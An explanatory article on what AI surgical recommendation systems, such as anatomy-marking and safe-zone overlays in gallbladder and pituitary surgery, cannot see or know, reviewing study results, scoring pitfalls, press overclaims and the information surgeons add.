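# What AI Surgical Recommendation Systems Cannot Know, and What Surgeons Must Add

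## What do AI systems in the operating room do, and what information do they receive?

Surgical recommendation systems are computer programs that mark, warn, predict or advise during an operation in order to influence what the surgical team does next. Some draw coloured outlines around organs on the surgeon's video screen. Others warn that the patient's blood pressure is about to drop, or show where the tip of an instrument sits on a scan from the week before. Developers train many of them on recordings of past operations. In use, each system receives only a few kinds of live data, and many receive only the picture from the surgeon's camera.

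The surgeon has information that the software lacks. During a gallbladder removal, for example, the software might colour a patch of tissue green, meaning safe to cut, when the surgeon has read a scan report that morning describing a bile duct that takes an unusual course through roughly that patch. The software never received the report and the image doesn't show the duct, so green can be a reasonable reading of the image even though it is the wrong place to cut. The scan report is an example of surgeon-only information, which is anything the surgeon knows and the system does not receive, whether or not somebody could have recorded it.

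### Gallbladder removal and the critical view of safety

Gallbladder removal is the best-studied operation in this field. Surgeons usually perform it as a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, working through small incisions and watching a camera image. The gallbladder hangs under the liver and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the small artery beside it. The main duct must stay intact, but the two ducts can look alike, especially when inflammation has stuck the tissues together.

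Damage to the main duct, called bile duct injury, can lead to sepsis, narrowing of the duct, repeated operations and sometimes death. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of research up to August 2026, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) put major injuries at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, or 0.4–1.5% including lesser injuries and bile leaks. They cite an analysis of 252 injuries that found the primary cause was a visual illusion in 97% of cases and clumsiness in very few. The surgeon typically mistook the main duct for the cystic duct and then operated, often competently, on the wrong structure.

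The standard defence is the critical view of safety, three conditions that the surgeon should meet before cutting either structure:

1. The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the ducts, is clear of fat and scar tissue.
2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver bed behind it.
3. Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

If all three hold, the two structures should be the cystic duct and its artery. Severe inflammation can make the view unsafe or impossible to obtain, in which case the surgeon may leave part of the gallbladder behind or convert to open surgery. Surgeons also fail to obtain the view in less extreme cases. Cosma and colleagues describe a set of 431 videos in which only 4.33% showed the complete view.

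### Recognising, predicting and recommending

Recognising means naming something that is already in the data, such as a duct. Much of the work on surgical video is segmentation, in which the program assigns each pixel of the image to a structure or region. If the structure is visible, the image may contain everything the program needs to identify it correctly.

Some programs predict events, such as a fall in blood pressure over the next few minutes. These events also depend on what people do in the meantime, so even a perfect record of the present is not enough to predict them. The anaesthetist may already be injecting a drug that raises the pressure, or the surgeon may be about to release a clamp. A program that receives only the pressure trace has no access to either fact. Programs can also make predictions from video. The review *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* describes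 some that recognise the current step of an operation and then estimate how much operating time remains.

Recommending an action, such as cutting here, stopping, or converting to open surgery, requires predicting the result of each option and judging which result is best for this patient. Converting a gallbladder removal to open surgery gives better access to difficult anatomy, but it means a larger wound and a slower recovery. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the inflammation is, how much open surgery the surgeon has done, how fit the patient is, and what the patient agreed to beforehand. The camera shows only part of how bad the inflammation is, and none of the other factors.

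The output of a recognition program often looks like a recommendation. For the green patch, for example, experts drew safe and dangerous zones on images from past operations, and the program marks where such experts would probably have drawn them on the current image. It does not compare options. Cosma and colleagues therefore treat the zones as expert conventions and insist that marking a region as safe does not authorise anyone to divide tissue there.

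The stated goal of the *AENEAS project*, a neurosurgery research programme, was a display that could show the surgeon what to do in real time, "based solely on live intraoperative images". Danyal Khan, a London neurosurgical resident who works on a similar system, described a milder version to The National, an assistant that reassures the surgeon that experts would probably be moving on to the next phase at this stage. That might well be useful, but it is information about other people's operations and doesn't establish whether this patient still has tumour to remove.

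The table gives the typical inputs of five kinds of system. Individual products vary.

| Type of system | What it shows the team | Live inputs | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy marking | Outlines or colours on ducts, vessels, nerves | Camera image, sometimes with a fluorescent dye | Scans, patient history, touch, anything covered or out of shot |
| Safe and danger zones | Regions where cutting looks safe or unsafe | Camera image | All of the above, and the surgeon's plan for the next step |
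| Scan-based navigation | Position of an instrument on a scan | Earlier scan, tracked positions of instrument and patient | Movement of tissue since the scan, unless the team scans again |
| Tissue classification | Areas that look like tumour | Usually the camera image | The laboratory's findings, tissue below the surface |
| Blood-pressure warning | Alert that pressure will probably fall | Pressure waveform from an artery | Camera image, drugs about to go in, the surgeon's next move |

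Unlike the other systems, scan-based navigation gets its most detailed input from a scan made before surgery. The team must first align the scan with the patient's body on the table, a step known as registration. HospiMedica's *Headset-Based AR Navigation System Improves EVD Placement* describes one version for placing drains in the brain, in which the team aligns the scan using an infrared-tracked stylus and a headset then displays the planned path on the patient. Sarwin and colleagues, who work on guidance from live video, call such navigation less reliable once the brain has shifted during surgery, because the scan still shows its earlier position.

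Tissue classification programs use current images, but these show only the surface and vary for reasons unrelated to the tissue. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a review of surgery through the nose, lists factors that can disrupt such programs, including white balance, bleeding, a dirty lens and the surgeon's own style.

### How researchers score these systems

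Evaluators score a program by comparing its output with reference labels, which serve as the right answers. Experts usually make these labels by drawing outlines on still frames or by judging whether a video clip shows a given structure. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the structure in which the program finds it. Specificity is the share of cases without the structure in which the program correctly reports that it is absent.

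A single accuracy figure can hide poor sensitivity or poor specificity. Cosma and colleagues analyse the results of a program that looks for the main bile duct in video taken with a fluorescent dye. By their reconstruction, the duct was visible in 468 of the 499 test clips, and the program found it in 465, a sensitivity of 99.36%. In the 31 clips without the duct, it correctly reported no duct in only six, a specificity of 19.35%. Overall accuracy was still 94.39%, or 471 clips right, just three more than a program would get by reporting a duct in every clip.

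The reference labels also have limits. In one study of the cystic duct and cystic artery, the program's outlines overlapped with the experts' by 65%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that either outline covered. The experts' outlines overlapped with each other's by 70%, so the program came close to the experts' own level of agreement, and a score much above 70% would have been hard to interpret.

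Sometimes the label is the surgeon's opinion. Researchers ran one program live during 40 planned gallbladder removals and compared its assessment of the critical view with the operating surgeon's report. The program agreed in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon reported the view as complete, and in all six where the surgeon did not. Its specificity was therefore 100%, but with only six operations, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%. If the surgeon wrongly believed the view was complete in any operation, the program would have been scored as correct for making the same mistake.

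### How far the systems have come

Cosma and colleagues sorted 39 reports on gallbladder systems by the most advanced test that each had passed.

| Most advanced test | Reports |
|---|---|
| Offline trial or internal validation | 24 |
| Validation on later cases, at other hospitals or at several centres | 8 |
| Feasibility test in the operating room | 6 |
| Follow-up after deployment | 1 |
| Controlled comparison showing benefit to patients | 0 |

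Of the first 24 reports, five had no clearly independent test cases. The only report with follow-up was on SurgSmart, a program that grades the critical view from video. After three hospitals adopted it, quality scores improved for 15 of 18 surgeons. The study had no comparison group and measured how well surgeons achieved the view, not patient outcomes. No report showed fewer bile duct injuries.

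The 39 reports also represent far fewer than 39 independent efforts, since several groups published multiple papers on the same program or the same videos. Three of the papers are about GoNoGoNet, the best-known system for identifying safe and danger zones. The reports include few difficult operations, where a surgeon would most want help.

The last row is empty partly because major injuries are rare, so a trial would need many patients to detect a reduction. If major injury occurs in 0.3% of operations and a program halves that rate, a trial with the usual statistical settings (80% power, 5% significance) would need around 15,600 patients in each arm to show it. No trial of any size has yet randomised patients or surgical teams to gallbladder surgery with or without such a program and compared clinical outcomes. The lack of proof therefore does not count heavily against the software, but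 it does mean that anyone who claims the software prevents injuries is guessing.

Surgeons, for their part, mostly do not use it. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries, and 42 of them (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during an operation. One used such tools often. The surgeons then looked at pictures of five functions and rated how useful each would be, from 1 to 5:

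| Function | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Answering through a model that handles images and language | 3.94 |
| Guiding decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the step of the operation | 3.36 |

The top of the table and the fourth row are consistent with surgeons trusting software to recognise things but doubting its recommendations. This does not explain the last row, because naming the current step is also recognition. A likelier explanation for that row is that surgeons already know which step they are on. The respondents were also probably receptive to the technology, since Badaloni and colleagues recruited them at a hands-on course in minimally invasive surgery and asked them to pass the survey on to their teams. The survey used still images, so it could not test how surgeons would react to a flickering overlay in the middle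 of an operation.

Hospitals have nonetheless begun to try these systems on patients. In June 2026, surgeons at St Mark's, a bowel hospital in London, used Eureka, a Japanese system, while removing part of the bowel of a woman in her 60s. This was its first use in the UK and its first in surgery outside Japan, according to The Independent's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026). Eureka analyses the live image and colours different tissues in it, such as nerves in green and connective tissue in turquoise. The surgeon can keep the colours on or have them pulse, according to London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon*.

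The trust says that Eureka picks out subtle structures that are hard to distinguish with the naked eye, and a program trained on thousands of labelled videos may well do so. But it cannot detect a nerve that lies under fat and leaves no trace in the image. This limits the claim of the operating surgeon, Kapil Sahnan, who told reporters that the tool points out "the hidden structures which perhaps you can't see". Sahnan also said that work was still under way to prove the advantage, and St Mark's is one of the sites helping to evaluate the system.

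### The University College London pituitary study

The most detailed public record of such a system in live use comes from a different operation, the removal of a pituitary tumour. The pituitary gland is about the size of a marble and sits in a bony hollow, the sella, at the base of the brain. The carotid arteries run on either side of it and the optic nerves pass just above. Surgeons reach it through the nose with a camera. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* reports that in May 2026 a team at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery performed this operation with a program from University College London (UCL) running on the live video.

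*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports on a program that marks anatomy in live surgical video. To train and test it, two residents outlined the anatomy on 2,157 frames from 110 earlier operations, and a senior surgeon spot-checked their work. In a test on 13 patients whose videos were kept out of training, the program found 88.0% of the pixels that belonged to the sella and 13.6% of those that belonged to the carotid arteries. The researchers then retrained it on all 110 patients and added each new trial patient to the training data during the trial.

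To keep the program out of the way, the team left the surgeon's main screen unchanged and showed the outlines on a second monitor, which was off until somebody pressed a foot pedal. A percentage beside each label could show the program's confidence. Khan and colleagues write that they deployed it for training and education, not as a primary means of supporting decisions.

They enrolled eight patients, and the program ran in six. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to start properly after a reboot because of a single configuration fault, and the operations went ahead without it. (A preprint from June, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, gave six patients and four successful runs. The October paper includes two more patients from a later operating session.)

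In the six operations where the program ran, the researchers recorded no surgical complications and no significant distraction of the surgeon. Its accuracy varied. In the first operation, the program marked only the sella, and part of the marking wrongly covered a carotid artery. The team added the arteries afterwards. In the fourth case, the program marked only the centre of the artery's bulge. Its outlines were only partly correct in the sixth case and had improved by the eighth. Instruments in front of the camera distorted the overlay. The staff who used the system rated their trust in it at a median of 4.3 out of 7, which seems appropriate.

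Press coverage made bolder claims. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reported the first brain surgery "guided live by artificial intelligence", on a 48-year-old man from Bedfordshire. *World-First AI Brain Surgery Helps Save Patient’s Sight* (EMJ) went further, claiming that the AI had replaced scans taken before the operation and had reduced the risk of blindness or stroke.

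The Bedfordshire patient was almost certainly the first of the eight. Khan and colleagues name nobody, but their first case is a 48-year-old man with a tumour of the right kind and size, treated at the same hospital by the same surgeon, Hani Marcus. An article written jointly by Marcus and the Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity, removes most of the remaining doubt. It presents the Bedfordshire patient as the first to have the surgery, then describes this study.

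That makes the press accounts hard to reconcile with the record. UCL's announcement, as Human Progress reprints it, described the AI as highlighting critical structures and helping to identify risky areas to avoid. In the first case, though, the program was built to mark only the sella, the surgeon's target, and it wrongly extended that marking over one of the arteries the surgeon most needs to avoid. The claim about scans looks like a misreading of the same announcement, which said only that the AI analysed live video "rather than using pre-surgery scans". That phrase describes the program's input, and the surgeons had not given up their scans. Khan and colleagues note that the team used the program at the points where the surgeons also routinely use scan-based guidance.

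Khan and colleagues claim that theirs is the first series of patients to use pixel-by-pixel outlines of structures in live neurosurgery and also report human factors and clinical results. They acknowledge that an earlier program, from the AENEAS project, had already drawn boxes around structures during live pituitary surgery.

The program could have influenced a decision during surgery, so "teaching aid" does not fully describe it. In a copy of the trial record at Syfrah (2026), the output goes to tablets for residents and nurses, not to the lead surgeon. But in the operations, the surgeon controlled the pedal, and the team switched the outlines on to orient itself just before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. Khan and colleagues concentrated on the program's errors and paid less attention to whether it ever changed a surgeon's mind for the better. The patient's sight recovered,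 but this often happens after surgeons remove a tumour that presses on the optic nerves. The brain tumour charity brainstrust cautioned at the time that one case cannot show that the AI caused the result.

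## What can a system that sees only the camera image miss?

The camera in a gallbladder removal is a thin telescope that enters through a small cut, usually near the navel. It records light reflected from the surfaces in front of it. A program that receives only this image has no direct information about anything beneath those surfaces, and it also misses much of what happens outside the frame.

### What the camera leaves out

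The main bile duct often runs under fat, and if the fat is thick enough, the camera image shows no sign of the duct. A thinner layer may bulge or slide over the duct when the surgeon pulls on the tissue. Surgeons learn to read such signs, and a program might too, but only when the signs are visible in the image.

Depth is hard to judge because the usual image is flat. A vessel that seems from one angle to run into the gallbladder may be the small cystic artery, which the surgeon has to cut, or the artery to the right half of the liver looping close behind, which the surgeon must not cut. Surgeons tell the two apart by moving the camera, or by lifting the vessel with an instrument and watching what moves with it.

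Smoke, instruments and blood can also block the camera's view. The heated hook that divides tissue makes smoke, and the grasper on the neck of the gallbladder covers part of the area the surgeon is trying to judge. If the cystic artery bleeds, blood can fill the triangle just when the surgeon needs to place a clip precisely. The current frame may then show little but blood, though the surgeon remembers where the duct was a minute earlier.

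Traction can distort the anatomy that the camera shows. To open up the triangle, the team pulls the gallbladder up over the liver and its neck out to the side. A pull in the wrong direction can bring the cystic duct into line with the main bile duct, so that the two look like one continuous tube. Cosma and colleagues list excessive traction among the things that distort the view, along with scarring, a shrunken gallbladder, a stone stuck in its neck and a poor camera angle. The surgeon can feel the pull and relax it to see whether the picture changes, but a program that only marks the image can do neither.

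The video does not show events outside the frame. Surgeons often bring the camera close to see fine detail, and a heated instrument can then touch the bowel out of view. The burned bowel may not leak until days later.

Many programs also judge each frame separately, but the critical view of safety is hard to establish from one picture. The surgeon inspects the triangle from the front and from behind, and a single frame shows only one side. Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, describe a scoring method with which reviewers correctly identified the view in 96.5% of videos but only 70% of still images. A program that handles frames one at a time has the same limitation as a reviewer with stills. Developers can fix this by combining frames over time, as some programs for recognising the steps of an operation already do,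 but combining frames cannot reveal a duct that stayed under fat throughout the operation.

### Why marking one duct does not rule out another

The third condition of the critical view is that two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder. A program that outlines ducts cannot establish that there is no third structure. If it marks only one duct, there may be no other, or there may be one that the image does not show. The image can be identical in both cases, and when it is, the program produces the same output.

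The dissection supports the claim that only two structures enter the gallbladder, because the surgeon removes fat and scar until no tissue remains in which another duct could lie. A program can help by judging whether the hepatocystic triangle looks clear, but it can judge only the sides that the camera has shown. X-ray or fluorescence imaging of the ducts can add evidence that the ordinary camera image lacks.

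The usual accuracy scores do not count structures hidden from the camera, because experts draw the reference labels on the same images the program sees. A duct that nobody can see gets no label, so missing it does not lower the program's score. Suppose 100 patients each have a visible cystic duct and ten of them also have an extra duct hidden under fat. A program that outlines all the visible ducts and none of the hidden ones has a measured sensitivity of 100%, even though it missed a duct in ten of the patients.

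### GoNoGoNet, step by step

*Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (Madani, Namazi and colleagues, 2020) introduced GoNoGoNet, the program mentioned earlier that identifies safe and dangerous zones. Other networks have followed in the six years since, but few systems have had their mistakes examined so closely.

The developers started with an unusually broad collection of videos, showing gallbladder removals by 153 surgeons at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Fernicola and colleagues report that the developers used 290 videos, though a table in the same review lists 308. The developers took ten frames from each video, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut. Three surgeons drew the zones on each frame, and a fourth, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed the drawings.

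*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) defines the Go zone as the part of the hepatocystic triangle close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, where dissection has a low probability of causing a major bile duct injury. The No-Go zone is the deeper part of the triangle, the tissue around the main bile duct, the place where vessels and ducts enter the liver, and everything below. Some tissue belongs to neither zone.

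The network passes each frame through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns, such as the curve of the gallbladder against the liver. Another component summarises the frame at several scales and combines the summaries with local detail, so a pixel's score depends on its surroundings as well as its own colour. Yellow fat beside the gallbladder can therefore be labelled Go while identical-looking fat lower down is not. This is sensible in ordinary anatomy, but it means the program relies on structures being roughly where they usually are.

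The model outputs a probability for every pixel. The display can show these as a heat map or colour only the pixels above a chosen threshold. GoNoGoNet consists of two such models, one for each zone, and overlays their outputs.

The developers tested the program with tenfold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They used two scores to measure how well the program's zone matched the experts' zone. Intersection over union, also used in the cystic duct study described earlier, is the area the two zones share divided by the total area they cover. F1, also called the Dice score, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two zones' areas.

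F1 is higher than intersection over union for the same partial overlap. If two zones each cover 100 pixels and share 70, the F1 score is 70% but the intersection over union is 70/130, or 54%. GoNoGoNet's scores for the Go zone were close to these. For the No-Go zone, its F1 was 83% and its intersection over union was about 70%.

These tests used labels from the developers' own experts, so *Validation of an artificial intelligence platform* (Laplante, Namazi and colleagues, 2023) compared the program with the consensus of six high-volume surgeons from the safe-cholecystectomy task force of SAGES, an American society of endoscopic surgeons. The six drew zones on 47 frames from 25 new videos. The program did almost as well as before on No-Go zones but clearly worse on Go zones, where it found only about half of the area the panel considered safe.

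Accuracy was 92% for both zones, which sounds much better than it is. The sensitivity and specificity imply that the panel's Go zone covered only about 11% of a typical frame, so a program that coloured nothing would have been right on about 89% of the pixels.

Corallino and colleagues also describe a 2024 follow-up by Protserov and colleagues, who used 314 videos and two other network designs, U-Net and SegFormer. The table combines the results. "Found" is the share of the experts' zone that the program marked, and "correct" is the share of the area the program marked that was inside the experts' zone.

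| Test | Go: F1 | Go: found | Go: correct | No-Go: F1 | No-Go: found | No-Go: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoNoGoNet, original test | 70% | 69% | 74% | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| GoNoGoNet, outside panel | 58% | 52% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 2024 follow-up, U-Net | 57% | 82% | 48% | 76% | 92% | 68% |
| 2024 follow-up, SegFormer | 60% | 75% | 53% | 76% | 92% | 68% |

The tests used different frames and labels, so small differences between rows mean little. The Go zone scores worse in every test, partly because it is smaller, so the same error at the edge reduces its overlap more. The edge of the Go zone also depends more on judgement, while the No-Go zone contains some large landmarks.

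The networks in the follow-up found more of each zone by marking areas that were too large. U-Net's Go zones were on average 92% larger than the experts', and SegFormer's were 48% larger. An F1 score counts oversized safe and danger zones as the same kind of error, although an oversized danger zone makes the surgeon more careful than necessary, while an oversized safe zone can lead the surgeon to cut where the experts would not have.

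Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, tested more directly whether the zones would have flagged real injuries. They ran GoNoGoNet on 11 videos of operations in which the surgeon injured a bile duct and 11 videos of operations on inflamed gallbladders that experts considered safely done. In the injury videos, the share of contacts between instrument and tissue that fell outside the Go zone was 33.6 percentage points higher. Fernicola and colleagues describe these contacts as falling in No-Go zones, a stronger claim than the study supports. Some difference was to be expected because the researchers chose the comparison videos for being safe.

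Even with the Go threshold at its strictest, two of the 11 actions that caused the injuries fell in the Go zone, which the program had marked as safe. Four fell in the No-Go zone and five outside both zones. An alarm for entering the No-Go zone would therefore have sounded for four of the 11 injuries. An alarm for leaving the Go zone would have sounded for nine, but probably with many false alarms, since surgeons also handle tissue outside that zone in operations that go well. With so few cases, these proportions are very uncertain, and a video replay cannot show whether the surgeon would have heeded a warning.

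### How experts make the labels

Experts who draw safe and dangerous zones on a still frame work from much the same information as the program. They cannot touch the tissue, move the camera or look up the patient's scan. Their drawing records what a good surgeon would conclude from that picture, so a program could match it perfectly and still mark a dangerous spot as safe.

Labels from the operating surgeon have a different weakness, because surgeons can report the critical view more often than reviewers find it on video. Fernicola and colleagues cite a study of 54 operations in which the surgeons reported the critical view every time, while reviewers found it in 64% of the videos. The gap was wider in a study by Nijssen and colleagues, although reviews disagree about the figures. Fernicola and colleagues give 80% by the surgeons' notes and 10.8% on video, while Sonoda, Abe and colleagues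 (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, give 72% and 35.2%.

Sonoda and colleagues' own pilot study of a newer gallbladder system shows how choices about labels affect a score. The system marks the surface of the gallbladder and an "alert zone" around the main bile duct. Landmarks from the Tokyo Guidelines, a widely used set of recommendations for inflamed gallbladders, define the upper edge of the alert zone, so it depends less on an expert's impression than GoNoGoNet's zones do. The system colours the alert zone green, so surgeons who associate green with safety would need to unlearn that association. The researchers trained the system on 73 operations and tested it on 100 frames from ten other operations. Intersection over union was about 70% for the alert zone and 73% for the gallbladder surface, whether the labels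 came from an expert on the team or from an outside expert.

For training, the team picked images in which the structures were clearly identifiable and discarded any with blur, mist or water droplets. For testing, they selected frames at random, but the paper doesn't establish whether someone removed the obscured ones. If obscured frames stayed in, the system was tested on conditions it hadn't been trained for, and its score is lower than it would be on clear views. If someone removed them, the score applies only to clear views and is too high for a whole operation.

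The score probably overstates how well the system would do on an ordinary hospital's full list of patients, because the team excluded everyone with moderate or severe inflammation from both training and testing. Eight of the ten test patients had gallstones without acute inflammation, and average blood loss was 9 mL, about two teaspoons.

One landmark for the upper edge of the alert zone is the point where the neck of the gallbladder narrows into the cystic duct, which is often hidden before dissection. On these early images, the experts placed that point with the help of images taken after the surgeon had exposed it. This makes the label more accurate, but it also makes the test harder because the label contains information that the frame may not. The measured overlap may therefore be lower than it would be against an expert who drew from the early frame alone. A program can still score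 well by learning where the junction usually is. On an early image, then, the edge of the zone is partly a prediction about covered tissue, although on screen it looks like an outline of something visible.

The team also tested ten trainees on ten-second clips. The trainees chose a safe point for the first incision in 58% of answers without the overlay and 90% with it. For recognising the gallbladder surface, the figures were 70% and 92%. (The paper's discussion section gives slightly different numbers.) These gains are large, but the incision questions tested whether trainees followed the rule shown on the screen by the alert zone, so the overlay nearly displayed the answer. Sonoda and colleagues also warn that testing on recorded clips may have overstated the benefit.

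### Would software break the visual illusion?

The argument for using such programs in the operating room relies heavily on the analysis of 252 bile duct injuries mentioned earlier, which traced 97% of them to a visual illusion. Way, Stewart and colleagues published that analysis in 2003, drawing on human factors research and cognitive psychology.

The 97% is a share of injuries, so it does not show how often surgeons fall for the same illusion but notice in time. Analysts also had to reconstruct what each surgeon had perceived, already knowing how the operation ended. Still, competent surgeons sometimes carefully cut the wrong duct, and an illusion explains this better than poor skill does.

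If the cause is an illusion, a second observer that does not share it should help, and software may be able to fill that role. Once surgeons have decided which duct is which, they tend to interpret later evidence to fit that decision. A program that processes each frame independently isn't influenced by earlier decisions, and it doesn't get tired or feel pressure to finish.

There is some evidence that an overlay can change people's minds. In a study by Endo and colleagues, summarised by Corallino and colleagues, four beginners and four experts marked landmarks on images and could revise their marks after seeing the program's output. They changed 27% of the marks, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer. The remaining changes, about 8% of all marks, were not judged safer. The study excluded cases with severe inflammation or abnormal bile ducts, the conditions in which an illusion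 is most likely.

The program works from the same misleading image as the surgeon. When traction has pulled the two ducts into line, they resemble a long cystic duct, and the network has been trained to label that pattern as one. It has also learned statistical regularities from ordinary operations, which act somewhat like a surgeon's expectations. *SurgXBench* (Cheng and Zhao, 2026) examined which parts of the image influenced the answers of surgical vision-language models, and found that the models often relied on weak contextual cues instead of clinically meaningful evidence. A program that recognises a cystic duct partly because the surgeon is holding a clip applier next to it would confirm the surgeon's mistake.

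Whether software helps therefore depends on where the illusion comes from. When the picture contains a clue that the surgeon overlooked, such as a duct that is too wide or that continues behind the gut, a program could catch it, especially if the people who labeled its training pictures knew how the anatomy turned out, as Sonoda and colleagues' experts did when they labeled the edge of the alert zone. But when two different anatomies produce the same picture, no amount of training on pictures can separate them. The surgeon then needs a different picture and can get one by relaxing the traction, moving the camera or dissecting further.

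Nobody has measured how many of the 252 injuries, or of any others, fall into each of these two situations. GoNoGoNet marked the sites of two injuries as safe, which shows that software can go wrong at the same spot as the surgeon. It left the sites of nine others outside the safe zone, which suggests that it would often avoid the surgeon's mistake. A good program would probably dispel some illusions, but there is no evidence that it would prevent most of the 97%.

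### Inflamed and unusual anatomy

Inflammation thickens tissue, sticks structures together and makes everything bleed more easily, so it worsens nearly every limit of the camera image. Developers have also tested their systems least on inflamed tissue. Corallino and colleagues list the exclusion criteria of 25 studies. Nine left out patients with more than mild or moderate inflammation, or with unusual or hard-to-see anatomy. Six others left out operations where the surgeon used a fallback, such as removing only part of the gallbladder, working from the top down or converting to open surgery. Only eight listed no exclusions.

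One of these studies reported encouragingly high detection rates for landmarks in mild to moderate inflammation, but there are few results for severe inflammation. Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge that their system's usefulness there, "where it is most needed", remains unproven, and that they have not tested it on rare anatomical variants. They add that the plane of dissection in the Tokyo Guidelines should be safe whatever the variant. That may be true, but the program still has to draw the plane in the right place on anatomy it has not been tested on.

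This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the case in front of it. In surgical video, the difference can come from the patient, the surgeon's technique, the make of camera or the way the recorder compresses the image. The Surgical Data Science Collective, a non-profit organisation that collects surgical video, worked with researchers at the University of Chicago on programs that identify instruments in brain surgery through the nose. *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* (Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model named every instrument correctly in 98.6% of the frames it had trained on, but in only 39.6% of frames from operations it had not trained on.

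Much of that drop came from rare instruments. One type of suction device appeared in only 94 training frames but in 497 test frames, and a version of the model trained for longer missed it every time. Rare duct variants could cause the same problem, because even a large collection of videos may contain only a handful of examples of each.

### General vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language, and their training covers far more than surgery. Skobelev and colleagues tested whether this helps them cope better with the unfamiliar. They used instruments, which are a fair starting point because they are rigid, shiny and usually in plain view. A frame counted as correct only if the model named every instrument in it and no others.

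On the brain surgery videos, 19 openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma, MedGemma, Llama and LLaVA families had to identify the instruments in each frame from a list of 31 types. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 14.5% of frames right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 13.4%. The team could not send these videos to commercial models because of privacy rules, so they tested those models on a public set of gallbladder surgery videos with six instruments.

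| Model | Gallbladder frames fully correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, after training on this task | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m, a small specialised program | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% |
| Always answering "grasper and hook" | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, without that training | 6.9% |

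YOLOv12-m is about a thousandth the size of Gemma 3 27B, yet it scored 54.7% on the brain surgery videos, higher than every other model. The commercial models did far better than an untrained open model on the gallbladder videos, but those videos are public, and some of the commercial models may have been trained on them.

The evidence that people outperform AI at recognising surgical instruments is weaker than the headlines suggest. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* (2026) reports that non-experts "grossly" outperform AI. This rests on a remark by Skobelev and colleagues that their annotators, who had no clinical experience, learned to label the brain surgery instruments almost perfectly after minimal training. Reviewers corrected fewer than 10% of the frames, which supports the remark. But the annotators' labels became the answer key, so they were not an independent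 test of human accuracy, and the study has no human score for the gallbladder videos. The study also found that models with higher scores on general image tests tended to do slightly better on surgical instruments, whereas the article claims that massive amounts of general data make models worse at recognising them.

Grading the critical view of safety is harder for AI models than recognizing instruments. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 17 general and medical models on seven tasks, including grading this view on 96 gallbladder samples. They measured agreement with experts by kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.08. Three models were right 71.2% of the time but had a kappa of exactly zero, the same result a program would get by always giving each condition its most frequent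 grade. GPT-4o-mini and a medical model, Lingshu-32B, often marked conditions as met when the experts had given low scores, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

Zhang and colleagues did not include the strongest models of 2026, so their results don't show the limit of what current systems can do. To try to improve performance, they let 16 of the models search a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines and tutorial videos and use a tool that outlines objects in the image. In a matched comparison of five models, all five recognized instruments and actions better with these aids. For the critical view, three improved and two got worse. In some of those cases, a model had read the image correctly but changed its answer after retrieving text from a guideline.

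## What is lost when the patient's history and scans are missing or out of date?

A program that read the camera image perfectly would still lack much of what the surgeon knew before the patient came into the room. The patient's history, drug list and scans change what the surgeon should do, sometimes to the opposite, even though they often make no difference to what the image shows.

### Facts that reverse a recommendation

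The table lists seven such facts, with the course a surgeon would usually take in their absence.

| Fact from before the operation | Usual course | What the fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier abdominal surgery | Put the first instrument in near the navel | Bowel may have stuck to an old scar there, so the surgeon goes in somewhere else |
| Recent acute inflammation | Keep dissecting until the critical view is complete | Within weeks, swelling can turn into dense scar that binds the gallbladder to the main duct, so the surgeon may stop early and remove only part of the gallbladder |
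| Bile duct variant on a scan | Clip and cut the two structures entering the gallbladder | A duct that drains part of the liver may join the cystic duct, so the surgeon must cut closer to the gallbladder or not cut at all |
| Stent (a small drainage tube) in the main bile duct | Dissect along the neck of the gallbladder | The stent, and the infection that often led to it, can thicken the main duct and fix it to the neck, so the surgeon keeps further away |
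| Blood thinners | Peel the gallbladder off the liver and ignore slight oozing | The raw liver may bleed for hours, so the surgeon may leave the back wall of the gallbladder in place |
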